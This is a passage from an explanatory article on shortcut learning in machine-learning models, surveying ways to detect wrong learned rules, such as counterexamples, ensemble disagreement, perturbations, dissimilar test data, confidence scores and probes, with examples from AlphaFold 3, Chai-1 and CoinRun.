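These results are compatible because added data helps when it includes cases where the rules give different answers. A few levels with the coin in a new place are such cases, but another 25,000 structures of proteins with intact pockets mostly are not, since the family rule and the physical rule give the same answers on them. Škrinjar and colleagues point out that pharmaceutical companies hold records of molecules that failed to bind. Those records could be especially useful, because a model that relies on the protein's family alone would get many of them wrong.

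Developers who know about a shortcut can therefore choose data that removes it. A very large dataset may also remove shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but its size doesn't show which ones remain.

### How to detect a wrong rule

A single counterexample can be enough to reject a rule. It has to be an input on which the rule and its rival disagree and for which someone knows the right answer. Thinking of the rival rule is often harder than making the counterexample, which in CoinRun only requires moving the coin.

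When several rules fit the training data, models that differ only in their random starting values may learn different rules. Developers can train several such models and look for inputs on which their answers differ. This search needs no labels, so developers only have to label the inputs it finds. However, models biased toward the same kinds of rules can all learn the same shortcut, in which case their agreement is little evidence that their answers are correct.

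Another approach is to change one part of a real input. Some changes should affect the output, such as filling a pocket with bulky groups, while others should not, such as replacing the grass behind a cow with sand. The tester needs an independent way to check how the output should change, because intuition can be wrong. When Masters and colleagues added one methyl group, a small cluster of atoms, to a glucose molecule, Chai-1 placed the molecule completely outside its pocket. They described this as the expected response, but in their simulation the altered molecule stayed bound 81% of the time.

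Test data from a new source can reveal unsuspected shortcuts if it really differs from the training data. AlphaFold 3's test proteins had sequences less than 40% identical to any in the training data, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that such proteins could still have the same fold, pocket and way of binding a ligand as training proteins. They recommend measuring similarity in a way that suits the task. Reporting the error separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases, rather than only as an average, then shows whether it differs between them.

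The test can also pair familiar inputs with a new question, as the force experiment did. Vafa and colleagues turned this into a general method by training copies of a model on many small, made-up datasets whose outputs depend only on the quantities in the rule under test, such as masses, positions and velocities. If the original model has learned that rule, each copy should give similar outputs for orbits in similar states. Like a counterexample, this method needs a specific rule to test.

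A model's confidence score does not reliably show when its prediction is wrong. AlphaFold 3 scores its own predictions, and users commonly treat 0.6 or more as high confidence. In the tests on whole proteins, the average score was still 0.62 after the researchers replaced a fifth of the amino acids.

Finally, researchers can look inside the model. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which check whether a weighted sum of the network's internal values matches some quantity, such as the force. Probes can distinguish two models that predict almost equally well, but researchers must know which quantities to look for. Finding a quantity also doesn't prove that the model uses it. A probe could read the force with an R² of about 0.9 in the model with 100 past positions, although Liu and colleagues believe this model worked by fitting ellipses. To show that a model relies on a quantity, researchers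 have to change or remove it inside the network and see whether the output changes, as Nanda and colleagues did with the five angles.
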